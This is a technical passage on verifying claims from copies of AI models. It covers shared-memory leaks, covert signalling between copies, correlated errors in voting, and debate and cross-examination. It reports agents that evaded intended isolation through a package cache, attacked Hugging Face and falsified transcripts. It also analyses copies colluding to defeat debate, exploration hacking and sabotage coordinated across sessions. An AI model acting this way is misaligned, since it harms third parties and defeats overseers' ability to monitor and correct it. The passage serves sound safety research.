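$$\Pr[\text{pass round } n \mid \text{everything in rounds } 1,\dots,n-1] \le \tfrac56.$$

Copies with memory are therefore no more likely to have long winning streaks than copies without it. To score the rounds correctly, the verifier must divide the total number of passes by the total number of rounds, which gives copies with memory no advantage. If it instead calculates a separate pass rate for each question pair and adds the rates, copies with memory can gain a little.

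Barrett and colleagues give an example with the four question pairs of the CHSH game. Suppose the verifier has asked three of the pairs 33 times each and the fourth only once, and the copies have failed only on the fourth. They can switch to a plan that passes the fourth pair and fails one of the others. The fourth pair's pass rate jumps from 0 to 1/2 if it comes up next, while the pass rate of the pair they now fail drops only from 1 to 33/34 if that one comes up instead. The advantage disappears as the number of rounds grows.

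The bound also requires each copy to answer one round before seeing its question for the next. If each copy sees its questions for two rounds of the CHSH game before answering either, the copies can pass both with probability 10/16, compared with 9/16 when the rounds are played in sequence.

Memory that copies share within a round is a signalling channel. A round lasts from the moment the verifier sends its first question until it receives the last answer. If a memory service stores a summary of the first copy's conversation and loads it into the second copy's context before the second copy answers, it leaks the first copy's question to the second. An operator who wants the copies to learn between rounds should freeze the memory when a round starts and update it only after the last answer arrives.

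Some protocols compare answers to many questions as though they all came from one fixed table, so they don't have separate rounds in this sense. In the single-model version of the triangle game, for example, the verifier asks about two neighbouring corners and clears the context between the questions. If the model can save a note about the first corner and read it before answering the second question, its best pass rate rises from 2/3 to 1.

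The same problem affects both program checkers that assume a static program and Fortnow and colleagues' proof with thousands of provers. If an operator ran that proof as separate calls to one model, but every call wrote to a shared memory, the verifier would be questioning a single prover repeatedly. As a rule, answers that the verifier compares with each other belong to the same round, even if it asks for them at different times.

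### An experiment with a shared store

*Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) tested whether copies of a model would use a channel that nobody had told them about. The experiment used groups of four agents, all running the same model. Each agent got a short arithmetic task and a store for notes, which its instructions described as a place to save intermediate work. All four agents in a group used the same store, but no prompt mentioned other agents.

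Two of the agents had linked tasks that neither could finish alone. In one run, the first agent had to add the digits of 861298, which gives 34, and multiply the sum by C_A, a number it did not have. The second had to find C_A by adding the digits of 659838, which gives 39, and multiply it by the first agent's sum. Each agent saved its own sum in the store, looked again a little later, found the other's sum and submitted the correct answer, 1,326.

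The researchers built the experiment twice, with a second researcher working only from a written protocol. With GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, both agents linked by a shared store gave the right answer in 49 of 50 runs in one version and 47 of 50 in the other. When the researchers gave each agent a private store and kept the instructions identical, the number fell to 0 of 50 in both versions. Because this changed the channel itself, it shows that the shared store made the joint answers possible.

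An ordinary instruction to "check your workspace again before submitting" had nearly as large an effect. Without it, the number of runs in which any GPT-6 Astra agent read another's entry fell from 50 of 50 to 1 of 50 in both versions. The agents still looked at the store once at the start, when it was empty, but never looked again after their partner had written to it. They also saved their own results less often.

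An operator who tested the copies without that sentence might have concluded that they were isolated, although the channel was open throughout. Other models also looked safe but weren't. Gemini 3.7 Flash never used another agent's result in the main experiment because its agents wrote nothing down. When the researchers put the missing numbers in the store beforehand, its agents found and used them in every run.

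The experiment does not show that the agents meant to communicate. GPT-6 Astra's linked agents saved results just as often when the store was private, which is what they would do if they were only keeping notes for themselves. Some leaks were accidental. In one set of runs, GPT-5 nano agents chose the same generic names for their notes, such as "calc" and "temp", and most of the numbers that crossed between agents did so because one agent had overwritten another's note. The agents' intention makes no difference to soundness, because the second copy's answer depends on the first copy's question either way.

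### The package-cache incident of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a much larger group, tens of thousands of agents, on a set of cybersecurity tasks called ExploitGym. It meant to keep the agents fully isolated from one another, but they could all install software from the same internal package repository. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that some agents noticed traces of others' activity there and began to leave messages.

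Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined. By July 13, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had taken part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Some agents with identical tasks formed teams with what they called their exact duplicates. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, found that the agents together reached milestones that they could not have reached alone.

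According to METR, the package repository was not designed to keep its users' activity separate. OpenAI's technical report on the incident lists an earlier case, in May, in which agents also used the repository to communicate. Such a service fails the signalling test if one agent's requests can change what another agent sees, though an operator might leave it off a list of channels because its purpose is to deliver software.

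The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand long transcripts and missed a small part of the activity, so some of their counts are estimates. They also found that agents had made small-scale falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. A verifier that looks for leaks in the copies' logs should therefore record the traffic itself, where the copies can't change it.

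These agents were not provers in a multi-prover proof, and they ran on more than one model. But an operator who gives provers tools faces the same problem, because a list of known channels may be incomplete. Starting with no shared services and adding only those the proof needs is safer, preferably as separate read-only copies made before the verifier asks its questions.

### How much a short text can carry

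Some set-ups deliberately let a limited amount of text pass between copies. For example, the verifier might forward a short explanation after a reviewer has checked that it doesn't mention the question. The text can still carry information that its plain meaning doesn't reveal, and shared weights increase this risk. Copies of one model may be able to communicate this way without first agreeing on a code, as two people would have to, because the copies tend to choose and interpret signals in the same way.

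Shirnin and Kudelya (2026), in *For Your Eyes Only*, tested this with a signalling game. One instance of a model, the sender, gets two words, learns which is the target, and writes a description of each. A second instance, the receiver, sees only the words and the descriptions, and has to pick the target. Both know the rules, but they have no shared memory and have not agreed on a signal. Each pair comes up twice, with a different target each time, and counts as a success only if the receiver is right both times. Random guessing would succeed on 25% of pairs.

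When the sender could write anything, five of the seven models succeeded on more than 94% of the 300 word pairs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on all of them. The two weakest models succeeded on about 80% and 69%. Many senders simply stated which word was the target, which helps explain the high scores. When the researchers told the sender to hide its signal from an outside reader, most models did much worse, but the best one still succeeded nearly every time.

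The comparison between models is better evidence about shared weights. Shirnin and Kudelya took 30 word pairs that three models had each solved with a copy of themselves, and paired senders and receivers from different models. Success fell to between 40% and 83%, depending on the pairing. The sample is small, and matching pairs had a 100% success rate because the researchers chose only words those pairs had solved. Still, models often failed to read a signal that another model could read reliably, so a reviewer that runs on a different model might miss it as well.

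Using two different models as provers would not remove the risk. The mixed pairs still did better than chance, and soundness must hold for any code the provers could have agreed on beforehand. In the shared-store experiment, the task itself supplied part of a code by giving both linked agents the same names for the missing numbers.

### Limiting leakage by message length

The verifier therefore needs a limit on leakage that doesn't depend on understanding the text, and message length provides one. Kerenidis, Laplante and colleagues (2012) note in *Lower bounds on information complexity via zero-communication protocols and applications* that the parties cannot leak more information than the length of the messages they exchange. They may leak much less, but to measure the true amount the operator would have to know how the copies encode their signals.

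The counts can differ enormously. A reply that must be either "red" or "blue" carries at most one bit. A free sentence of 20 tokens, from a vocabulary of 100,000, could in principle carry

$$20 \times \log_2 100{,}000 \approx 332 \text{ bits}.$$

That capacity is the only limit that holds for every possible code, although ordinary sentences never use all of it because most sequences of tokens make no sense. The verifier can lower the limit by restricting replies to a short menu and converting each to a standard form before forwarding it. It also has to count everything else that can vary. If a reply can arrive in any of eight time slots, its timing carries up to three more bits. Silence counts too, because a copy that sends a message only when its corner is 2 reveals that its corner is not 2 by sending nothing.

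Once the verifier has a limit on the total leakage, it can make up for it with more rounds. To keep the chance of accepting the false claim about the triangle at or below $\varepsilon$, it needs $n$ rounds with

$$2^{c}\left(\tfrac56\right)^{n} \le \varepsilon.$$

Each leaked bit adds about 3.8 rounds. To keep the error below 1%, the verifier needs 406 rounds instead of 26 if the copies can exchange 100 bits over the whole test.

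This works only if $c$ limits the total leakage over all rounds. If the copies can leak a little in every round, $c$ grows with $n$, and the bound shrinks only if they leak less than $\log_2(6/5) \approx 0.26$ bits per round on average, or about one bit every four rounds.

In a related case, the provers receive the questions for all the games at once and may then exchange messages. Suruga found the exact threshold for how much communication they need, measured in bits per game. Below it, their chance of winning every game falls exponentially as the number of games grows, while slightly above it they can win every game with probability close to 1. The threshold depends on how much the provers must reveal about their questions to win a single game without error.

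For the triangle, it is at most 2/3 of a bit. The first copy only has to reveal whether its corner is 2, and a second copy with corner 1 already knows that the first copy's corner isn't 2. If the first copy can send a full bit in every round, the copies can win the game every time, and adding rounds does not restore the guarantee.

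## Why agreement between copies is weak evidence

A common way to get a more reliable answer is to ask several copies the same question and take the majority answer. This works well only if the copies make their mistakes independently, which multi-prover soundness does not require.

### How voting depends on independence

Suppose five voters answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

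$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}(0.8)^k(0.2)^{5-k}\approx 0.942.$$

Five copies of a model with deterministic decoding and the same prompt all give the same answer. If a single copy is right 80% of the time, their majority vote is also right 80% of the time.

Sampling at a non-zero temperature falls between these cases. With separate seeds, the copies answer each question independently, but they all have the same chance of getting it right, and that chance varies from question to question. Suppose the chance is 95% on four fifths of the questions and 20% on the rest. One copy is right 80% of the time. A majority vote among three copies raises this to 81.5%, but a vote among five gives only 81.1%. As the number of copies grows very large, accuracy approaches 80%, because the vote is almost always right on the easy questions and almost always wrong on the hard ones.

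*Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that a vote over more and more independent samples converges on the model's most probable answer, right or wrong. Voting therefore removes occasional errors, but when the most probable answer is wrong, adding votes makes the wrong result more certain. Mixing models doesn't fully solve this. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, analysed 174,384 votes by 28 language models. In their mathematical model, shared errors keep the error rate of majority voting above zero however large the committee grows.

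How much a vote helps depends on which kind of mistake is more common. In *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, Loo (2025) sampled Gemini 2.5 models repeatedly and had another model pick the most consistent answer. On a set of mathematics problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98% with one sample and 99.6% with 15. Loo considers this a poor return on 15 times the cost. But the extra samples removed four fifths of the errors, so most of those errors must have been occasional slips. The smaller Flash-Lite model gained only 0.4 points from 20 samples on a test of general knowledge.

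The benefit can also disappear entirely. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) used language models to stand in for individual voters, with five runs per voter. If each run were wrong with probability at most $\delta<\tfrac12$, independently of the others, a majority of $K$ runs would be wrong with probability at most

$$e^{-2K(1/2-\delta)^2}.$$

If each run had a 20% chance of error and the errors were independent, the majority vote of 50 runs would be wrong at most about one time in 8,100. But when models represented voters, Claude gave the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of the voters, and Llama did so for 84% to 90%. For the group that the models represented worst, five runs were not detectably better than one.

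### What the neighbour questions add

In the triangle game, asking every copy the same question is equivalent to asking only same-corner questions. Unlabelled deterministic copies always pass these, so only the neighbour questions can expose their false claim.

Five "yes" votes are much stronger evidence when they come from independent voters than when they come from identical copies. Suppose the verifier starts with even odds that a claim is true, and each voter is right 80% of the time whether or not the claim is true. A "yes" is then four times as likely for a true claim as for a false one, so five independent "yes" votes raise the odds to $4^5$, or 1,024 to 1. If the voters are identical copies, the first "yes" raises the odds to 4 to 1 and the other four add nothing, because the copies would repeat the first answer whether or not it was right.

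Now suppose the verifier asks the same copies about neighbouring corners, and they would always pass if the claim were true. If it is false, they pass at most 2/3 of the time, so each pass multiplies the odds that the claim is true by at least 3/2. Ten passes raise the odds to at least 57 to 1. If the copies might know their roles, the verifier has to mix in same-corner questions. Each pass then multiplies the odds by at least 6/5, and 23 passes are enough to reach 57 to 1. Neither calculation uses the model's accuracy on other questions, which the verifier may not know.

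### How often models agree without communicating

People who can't communicate often coordinate by choosing whatever stands out, such as the number 100 in a list from 1 to 100. Economists call such a choice a *focal point*. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) compared how well people and models do this.

The study used 28 multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments with about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. One question offers five times of the week, including Monday morning and Saturday night. Players got one of three instructions. Under "pick", they simply chose an option. Under "guess", they guessed what a partner would choose, and under "coordinate", both players scored only if they chose the same option. Each model answered each question 90 times, with the options in three different orders.

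If $m_j$ of $n$ players choose option $j$, the *coordination index* is the probability that two players picked at random chose the same option:

$$CI=\sum_j \frac{m_j(m_j-1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

Multiplying by the number of options gives a normalised index, which is about 1 if players choose at random and 2 if they match twice as often as that. Aharon and colleagues pooled three versions of Llama and two of Qwen, both families of open models:

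| Questions and instruction | People | Llama models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

People matched much more often under "coordinate" than under "pick", where they had no reason to agree. The models matched almost as often under "pick", so much of their agreement comes from shared habits, such as choosing the first option in the list. When Aharon and colleagues pooled seven models from three families, the models did clearly worse than people on the Nottingham questions. Restricting the players to one family raised the models' index substantially, because their answers varied less.

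Copies may agree even when they would do better by choosing differently. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested isolated copies with separate seeds, telling each that its counterpart was the same model. They scored each game from −1 for the worst joint outcome to 1 for the best, with 0 for a standard benchmark of uncoordinated play. Gemini 3.5 Flash achieved the best outcome in five of the seven types of game. But in games that reward players for choosing different actions, several open models scored below −0.5 because their copies kept choosing the same one.

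Copies of one model won't necessarily settle on a common plan either. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which the first player sees a cat or a dog and can switch on a light as a signal. The second player sees only the light, whose meaning they haven't agreed on, and guesses the animal. The two share a gain of 10 points if the guess is right and a loss of 10 if it is wrong. The first player can instead remove the wall between them, which lets the second player see the animal and guarantees 5 points.

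Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "on" for the cat, so its copies coordinated well with each other. In a game with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro failed to coordinate because GPT-5.2 took "on" to mean the dog. In its written reasoning, each model described its own choice as the usual or natural one.

Hayler and colleagues then told the models that their partner was an identical copy. The models did worse, although this information should have helped if each model had a stable idea of the natural signal. As first player, GPT-5.2 had removed the wall about 75% of the time. It now did so about 5% of the time and otherwise switched on the light whichever animal it saw, so its partner could learn nothing from the light.

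These failures don't affect soundness, but they matter for completeness, because honest copies may fail to settle on one correct colouring by themselves.

### Using different models

The obvious remedy for shared habits is to use models from different developers. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had one model, Qwen3-235B, write 12 solutions to each problem, then compared ways of choosing among them. One method was to take the most common answer among the 12. Another was to have four models, including Qwen, solve the problem once each and to take their most common answer.

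On 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the first method got 11 right and the panel got 17 right. Those 17 were all the problems for which at least one of the 12 solutions was correct. The panel also did better on the other tests, but by smaller margins. On graduate-level science questions, the margin was 2.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

Liu's explanation is that different models' wrong answers tend to scatter, while their correct answers coincide. The method fails when all the models give the same wrong answer, which happens with probability

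$$s^M\,\mathbb{E}\big[(1-p)^M\big].$$

Here $M$ is the number of models, $p$ is the chance that a model answers a given question correctly, and $s$ is the chance that a wrong answer is the most tempting one. Liu measured this rate at zero on the competition problems, 3% on the science questions and 14.3% on a broad test with ten options per question. Identical deterministic copies always give the same answer, so their rate equals the model's error rate, which is 20% in the earlier example.

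*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that different models share many of their mistakes. The study compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

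Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although no public information connects them.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from the models' accuracy. Across 130 models, the more capable ones made mistakes that were more alike, even when only models from different developers were compared. When nine models graded others' answers, they gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after allowing for accuracy. So even if a verifier uses a different model as its judge, that judge may overlook the same mistakes.

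Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, convert such correlations into a number of independent judges. If $n$ judges' errors have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, averaging over the judges reduces random variation only as much as averaging over

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

independent judges would. For identical copies $\bar\rho=1$, so $n_{\text{eff}}=1$ however many there are. Hossain and colleagues had models choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs whose correct choice was known:

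| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six strong models and five small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three strongest judges came from three companies, but a vote among them was only about one point more accurate than their average. At a correlation of 0.56, even an unlimited number of such judges would be equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. Adding the small models raised the equivalent number of independent judges to 3.8 but did not produce the most accurate majority vote, because the small models were usually wrong when they disagreed with the strong ones.

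Some of the correlation may come from errors in the answer key. If 4% of the reference answers were wrong and each judge independently made mistakes on 4% of the pairs, the judges would appear about 92% accurate and their apparent errors would have a correlation of about 0.46. Hossain and colleagues tested for this by flipping up to 10% of the reference answers at random, which barely changed their estimate for the small models. But those models make many mistakes of their own, so the test is less informative about the strong ones.

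Forecasting avoids this problem because predictions can be checked against what happened. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Among human forecasters, it is typically 0.1 to 0.3. Some correlation is normal because an unexpected event surprises everyone, but by the formula above, three forecasters with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

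In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. This comparison slightly understates the value of voting, because an operator may not know in advance which model is best. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, so a better way of settling their disagreements could in principle have scored much higher.

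### Refereed delegation

*Refereed delegation* is such a method for long computations. A client gives the same computation to several workers and accepts the result if they all agree. If two results differ, the client referees by asking both workers for the state of the computation at the halfway point. If these states match, the workers first diverged in the second half, and otherwise in the first.

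By repeating this, the client finds a single step that both workers started in the same state but finished in different states. It carries out that step itself and rejects the worker that got it wrong. Finding the step takes about 20 halvings for a computation of a million steps. The states may be too large to send, so the workers usually send short cryptographic fingerprints of them. The client then has to assume that nobody can find two states with the same fingerprint.

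The client gets the right result if at least one worker is honest, meaning that it runs the computation correctly and reports its states truthfully. The client doesn't need to know which worker is honest, and one is enough even if nine others are dishonest.

Identical copies may all fail together. If the model makes a mistake at step 400,000, every deterministic copy makes it too, so the client sees no dispute and accepts the wrong result. If five workers each fail on 20% of computations, all five fail on about 0.03% of computations when their failures are independent, but on 20% when the workers are identical copies. Weights that lead one copy to falsify a result deliberately also lead the others to do so.

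Copies with separate seeds do better when the client referees their disputes than when they vote. In the earlier example, each copy had a 20% chance of being right on a hard question. The majority of five copies is right only 6% of the time, but at least one copy is right 67% of the time. If the client could referee every dispute correctly, its accuracy over all the questions would be about 93%, compared with 81% for the vote.

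This depends on dividing the task into steps the client can check. A question about Colombian law has no such steps, so the client needs another way to settle disputes, such as debate.

| Method | What the client relies on | If all the copies make the same mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Most copies answer correctly | The mistake wins the vote |
| Refereed delegation | At least one copy is honest | There is no dispute, and the client accepts the mistake |
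| Multi-prover proof | No copy's answer depends on another's question | The verifier still rejects with at least the stated probability |

Replacing copies with different models can therefore improve a vote or refereed delegation, to the extent that the models' errors differ. It doesn't lower the soundness bound of a multi-prover proof, and it can make completeness harder to achieve, since two models may produce different correct colourings.

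## Copies as opponents in debate and cross-examination

Debate is a way to settle disputes when a referee cannot recompute the contested step. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) for training models on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two debaters each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A judge reads the whole exchange and picks the winner. The game is *zero-sum*, meaning that whatever one debater gains, the other loses.

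In an example from Irving and colleagues, someone asks where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge has to decide only the point where the debate ended, instead of comparing everything about the two places. The method depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute, which they call an empirical question.

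In the mathematical version, the judge is a fast program $H$. The first debater picks a statement $x$ to make $H$ accept the claim $q$, and the opponent picks a reply $y$ to make it reject. If both play perfectly, the judge accepts exactly when

$$\exists x\ \forall y\quad H(q,x,y)=1,$$

that is, when some $x$ survives every possible $y$. Longer debates add more alternating choices. If the number of turns may grow as a power of the question's length, debate covers all of PSPACE.

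### What the guarantee assumes

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, state the guarantee in a form that is easy to compare with the 1988 definition. Let $A$ be an honest debater for the claim, $B$ an honest debater against it, and $A'$ and $B'$ arbitrary ones. With $c$ above one half and $s$ below it, they require

$$\text{claim true:}\quad \text{for all } B',\ \Pr[V \text{ accepts } A, B'] \ge c$$

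$$\text{claim false:}\quad \text{for all } A',\ \Pr[V \text{ accepts } A', B] \le s.$$

Each line includes one honest debater, so neither covers $A'$ debating $B'$. Soundness in a multi-prover proof, by contrast, holds for every pair of provers, including pairs that plan their lies together.

A small case shows what can go wrong. Take the claim that there is a bit $x$ such that $x=y$ for every bit $y$. It is false, because whichever bit $x$ is, $y$ can be the other one. The first debater names $x$, the opponent names $y$, and the judge checks whether they are equal. An opponent who wants to win names the other bit, and the judge rejects. A cooperating copy repeats $x$, and the judge accepts:

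$$\max_x \min_y\,[x=y]=0, \qquad \max_x \max_y\,[x=y]=1.$$

Debaters who cooperate can also make the judge reject a true claim. For example, it is true that some bit $x$ satisfies $xy=0$ for every bit $y$, because $x=0$ works. But if the first debater names $x=1$ and the opponent names $y=1$, the product is 1 and the judge rejects the claim.

The triangle example works the same way. The first debater writes down a colour for each corner, someone picks a side of the triangle, and the judge checks that the corners at its two ends have different colours.

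| Who picks the side | Best pass rate for the false claim |
|---|---|
| An opponent who plays to win | 0 |
| The verifier, at random | 2/3 |
| A cooperating copy | 1 |

A real opponent is better than a random check because it directly challenges the bad side. If the opponent is a cooperating copy, repeating the debate does not help, because the copy points to a good side every time.

When the debaters cooperate, "for every $y$" effectively becomes "for some $y$", so the judge accepts whenever some transcript would satisfy it. If the judge also asks no random questions, debate can decide only problems in NP, instead of all of PSPACE. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) likewise treats debaters who optimise together as a single entity.

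Debaters also need a shared transcript, which would ruin a multi-prover proof. An opponent in a separate room who had to name $y$ without seeing $x$ could refute the claim about bits only half the time.

### Whether copies would cooperate

Suppose winning a debate is worth 1 to a debater and losing is worth −1. Suppose also that the debater gains $g$ if the judge accepts a particular false claim, and that it values its opponent's reward at $\alpha$ times its own. If it can refute the claim, refuting is worth $1-\alpha$ and keeping quiet is worth $-1+\alpha+g$. It keeps quiet when

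$$g > 2(1-\alpha).$$

A debater that cares only about its own result ($\alpha=0$) keeps quiet only if the false claim is worth more to it than the difference between winning and losing. If it cares equally about both copies ($\alpha=1$), the rewards cancel, and any interest in the false claim is enough to keep it quiet. Shared weights do not determine $\alpha$, but they make it likely that if one copy has an interest in a false claim, the other shares it.

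Sornwanee (2026), in *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates*, worked out how a small common interest affects debaters who otherwise care only about being selected. The debaters commit in turn to one of two answers, each seeing the earlier answers. If they disagree, they argue, and the human picks an answer. The debaters who gave that answer have equal chances of being selected. Their common interest is a slight preference for the human to be wrong, and the true answer is slightly easier to argue for. The debaters all tell the truth if their number is even and all lie if it is odd.

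With two debaters, a lone liar loses, because the true answer wins a one-against-one argument. If the first lies, the second does best by telling the truth and taking the whole prize. The first therefore tells the truth, and the second does the same. With three debaters, the majority wins. If the first two disagree, the third gets half the prize either way, so it follows its slight preference for lying. The second can foresee this and lies whatever the first has said, so the first lies too.

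The usual two-debater format works well here only because the debaters' common interest is small. By the same reasoning, both debaters would lie if the human's mistake were worth more than half the prize to them. They would also both lie if the false answer were easier to argue for, even if they slightly preferred the human to be right.

Debate researchers reply that training determines the debaters' goals. Irving and colleagues reward each debater only for winning, so no joint plan can benefit both. Remembering earlier debates doesn't change this, since optimal players of a repeated zero-sum game can treat each round separately. Irving and colleagues regard shared weights as an advantage because copies are equally strong, and a debater who is much stronger than its opponent may get away with lies. But they warn against rewarding both debaters for seeming honest, since the two could then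 collude on consistent lies. They also mention that a debater might hack the software so that both win forever, though its opponent could win by reporting the attempt.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton of Google DeepMind take a similar position in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They acknowledge that debate gives an accurate signal only if both models try as hard as they can to win, and that already misaligned models could easily collude. They propose starting with models that don't collude and training them in a way that gives them no reason to begin.

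In one set of experiments, a model called Alice solved mathematics problems, a model called Bob criticised the solutions, and a third model judged. Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge and kept earning more reward while its accuracy peaked and then fell. With Bob, Alice's accuracy rose to a higher level and stayed there. This closed about 45% of the gap between the best accuracy without Bob and the best accuracy from training on the correct answers.

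Bob competed, writing in bold and capitals and telling the judge that solutions contained catastrophic flaws. The team had to limit the length of Bob's visible criticism because, in early experiments without a limit, Bob fooled the judge and accuracy collapsed. This is some evidence that zero-sum training produces opponents, at least on competition mathematics, where a model has no obvious incentive to get a particular wrong answer accepted.

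However, training can only reinforce refutations that the model tries. If a copy refutes a certain kind of lie once in 1,000 debates, 10,000 debates will produce about ten refutations to reward. If it does so once in a billion, they will almost certainly produce none. A model is *exploration hacking* when it avoids a rewarded strategy so that training won't reinforce it.

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) call this a major gap. The paper, by four researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. One agent plays both sides during training, and the argument requires it to reach an approximate equilibrium, where neither side could do much better by changing its strategy. It isn't enough for performance to level off in training, because that may also happen with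 a model that avoids certain arguments.

One of their proposed tests is to freeze Alice and train Bob further. If Alice's reward hardly falls, Bob was probably not missing much. The test fails if Bob keeps avoiding the same arguments, so they also suggest sampling many attempts from a trusted model to estimate what a debater should have found.

Buhl and colleagues raise the possibility of coordination without communication at a different point, after training. Their safety case allows the agent a few bad actions in each work session, on the assumption that separate sessions cannot combine them. If sabotage takes ten bad actions and each session allows three, four coordinated sessions are enough. The developer resets the agent between sessions, but they note that the sessions might still coordinate because the same underlying system runs in all of them. Reaching a common plan this way gives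 copies no advantage in a multi-prover proof, because the proof's bound already allows for one, but it could defeat the safety case. Buhl and colleagues conclude that their case is not strong with current techniques.

### Questioning an earlier copy

In debates between people, dishonest debaters could exploit ambiguous words. *Writeup*, a 2020 account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of work at OpenAI, describes debates about physics puzzles in front of judges who knew less than the debaters. One puzzle concerned an iceberg with a large air bubble, floating in a tub. A dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases, so the water spills over. The displacement doesn't increase if "the iceberg" includes the air, and if it means only the ice, the displacement does increase but doesn't make the water spill over. The debater could switch meanings depending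 on which step the opponent attacked.

Their remedy was *cross-examination*:

1. A debater chooses something the opponent wrote earlier and asks a question about it, such as whether "the iceberg" includes the air.
2. The operator makes a copy of the opponent as it was just after writing the statement.
3. The copy answers without seeing anything that happened later.
4. The debater may repeat the question, perhaps ten times, and show the judge whichever answer it likes.

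The copy doesn't know which step the honest debater will attack, so it can't tailor its answer to the attack. If it gives a definite meaning, the honest debater attacks the step that this meaning makes false. If different copies give different meanings, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. Barnes and colleagues admit that a sufficiently evasive debater might still find a way around this.

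They couldn't copy people, so they suggested substitutes, such as teams of two in which one member leaves the room and later answers from the earlier notes. With a language model, the operator only has to restore a saved context and, as in the rewinding method of Guan and colleagues, the earlier state of any files the model can reach.

Cross-examination restores the isolation between provers that ordinary debate lacks. Each debater reads everything the other writes, but the copy being questioned cannot see later parts of the debate. If the copy decodes deterministically, its answers form a fixed table, like those of the second prover in the test by Babai and colleagues. Cross-examination thus raises the power of debate from PSPACE to NEXP, because the opponent has in effect committed to a table far too large to write down, and the debaters need to show the judge only a few of its entries.

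### A computation too long to read

Suppose a machine runs for $2^n$ steps, and its memory is so large that a description of its state would not fit in the whole debate. The dishonest debater falsely claims that the machine ends in state $C$.

If the states were short, the debaters could narrow the dispute to a single step in $n$ halvings, as in refereed delegation.

When the states are large, the dishonest debater can only describe them vaguely. After a couple of halvings, it has given vague descriptions of the start, middle and end of some stretch. Many exact middle states may fit the start and many others may fit the end, but none fits both. Whichever half the honest debater challenges, the dishonest one says it meant a middle state that fits that half. No reasonable number of questions within the debate can make it commit to one exact state.

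With cross-examination, the honest debater can question a copy taken at the beginning. For every time $k$ and every position $i$ in the machine's memory, let $S_k[i]$ be the bit that the copy would most often give as its answer. Together these bits define an exact state $S_k$ for every moment, although nobody has written the states down. The argument then goes as follows:

1. The states $S_0, S_1, \dots$ begin at the true starting state and end at the false state $C$, so somewhere a step from $S_j$ to $S_{j+1}$ breaks the machine's rules.
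2. At each halving, the honest debater challenges a half that contains such a step.
3. After $n$ halvings, the debate is about that one step. It involves only a few bits, which the dishonest debater has to state.
4. If those bits agree with $S_j$ and $S_{j+1}$, the judge sees that the step is wrong.
5. If a bit disagrees, the honest debater asks fresh copies from the beginning for that bit until one of them contradicts the claim.

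Refereed delegation uses cryptographic fingerprints to commit the workers to their states. Here the saved copy serves the same purpose without any assumption about what is hard to compute.

The last step requires each copy to have its own seed. If each copy gives the bit $S_j[i]$ with probability just over one half, independently of the others, the chance that ten copies all fail to contradict the liar is below one in 1,000. If all ten use the same seed and prompt, they give the same answer, and the chance that they all fail stays close to one half.

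### What one copy knows about another

Step 2 of this argument assumes that the honest debater knows the states $S_k$. Barnes and colleagues justify this by saying that the debaters are copies of each other, so each knows everything the other knows.

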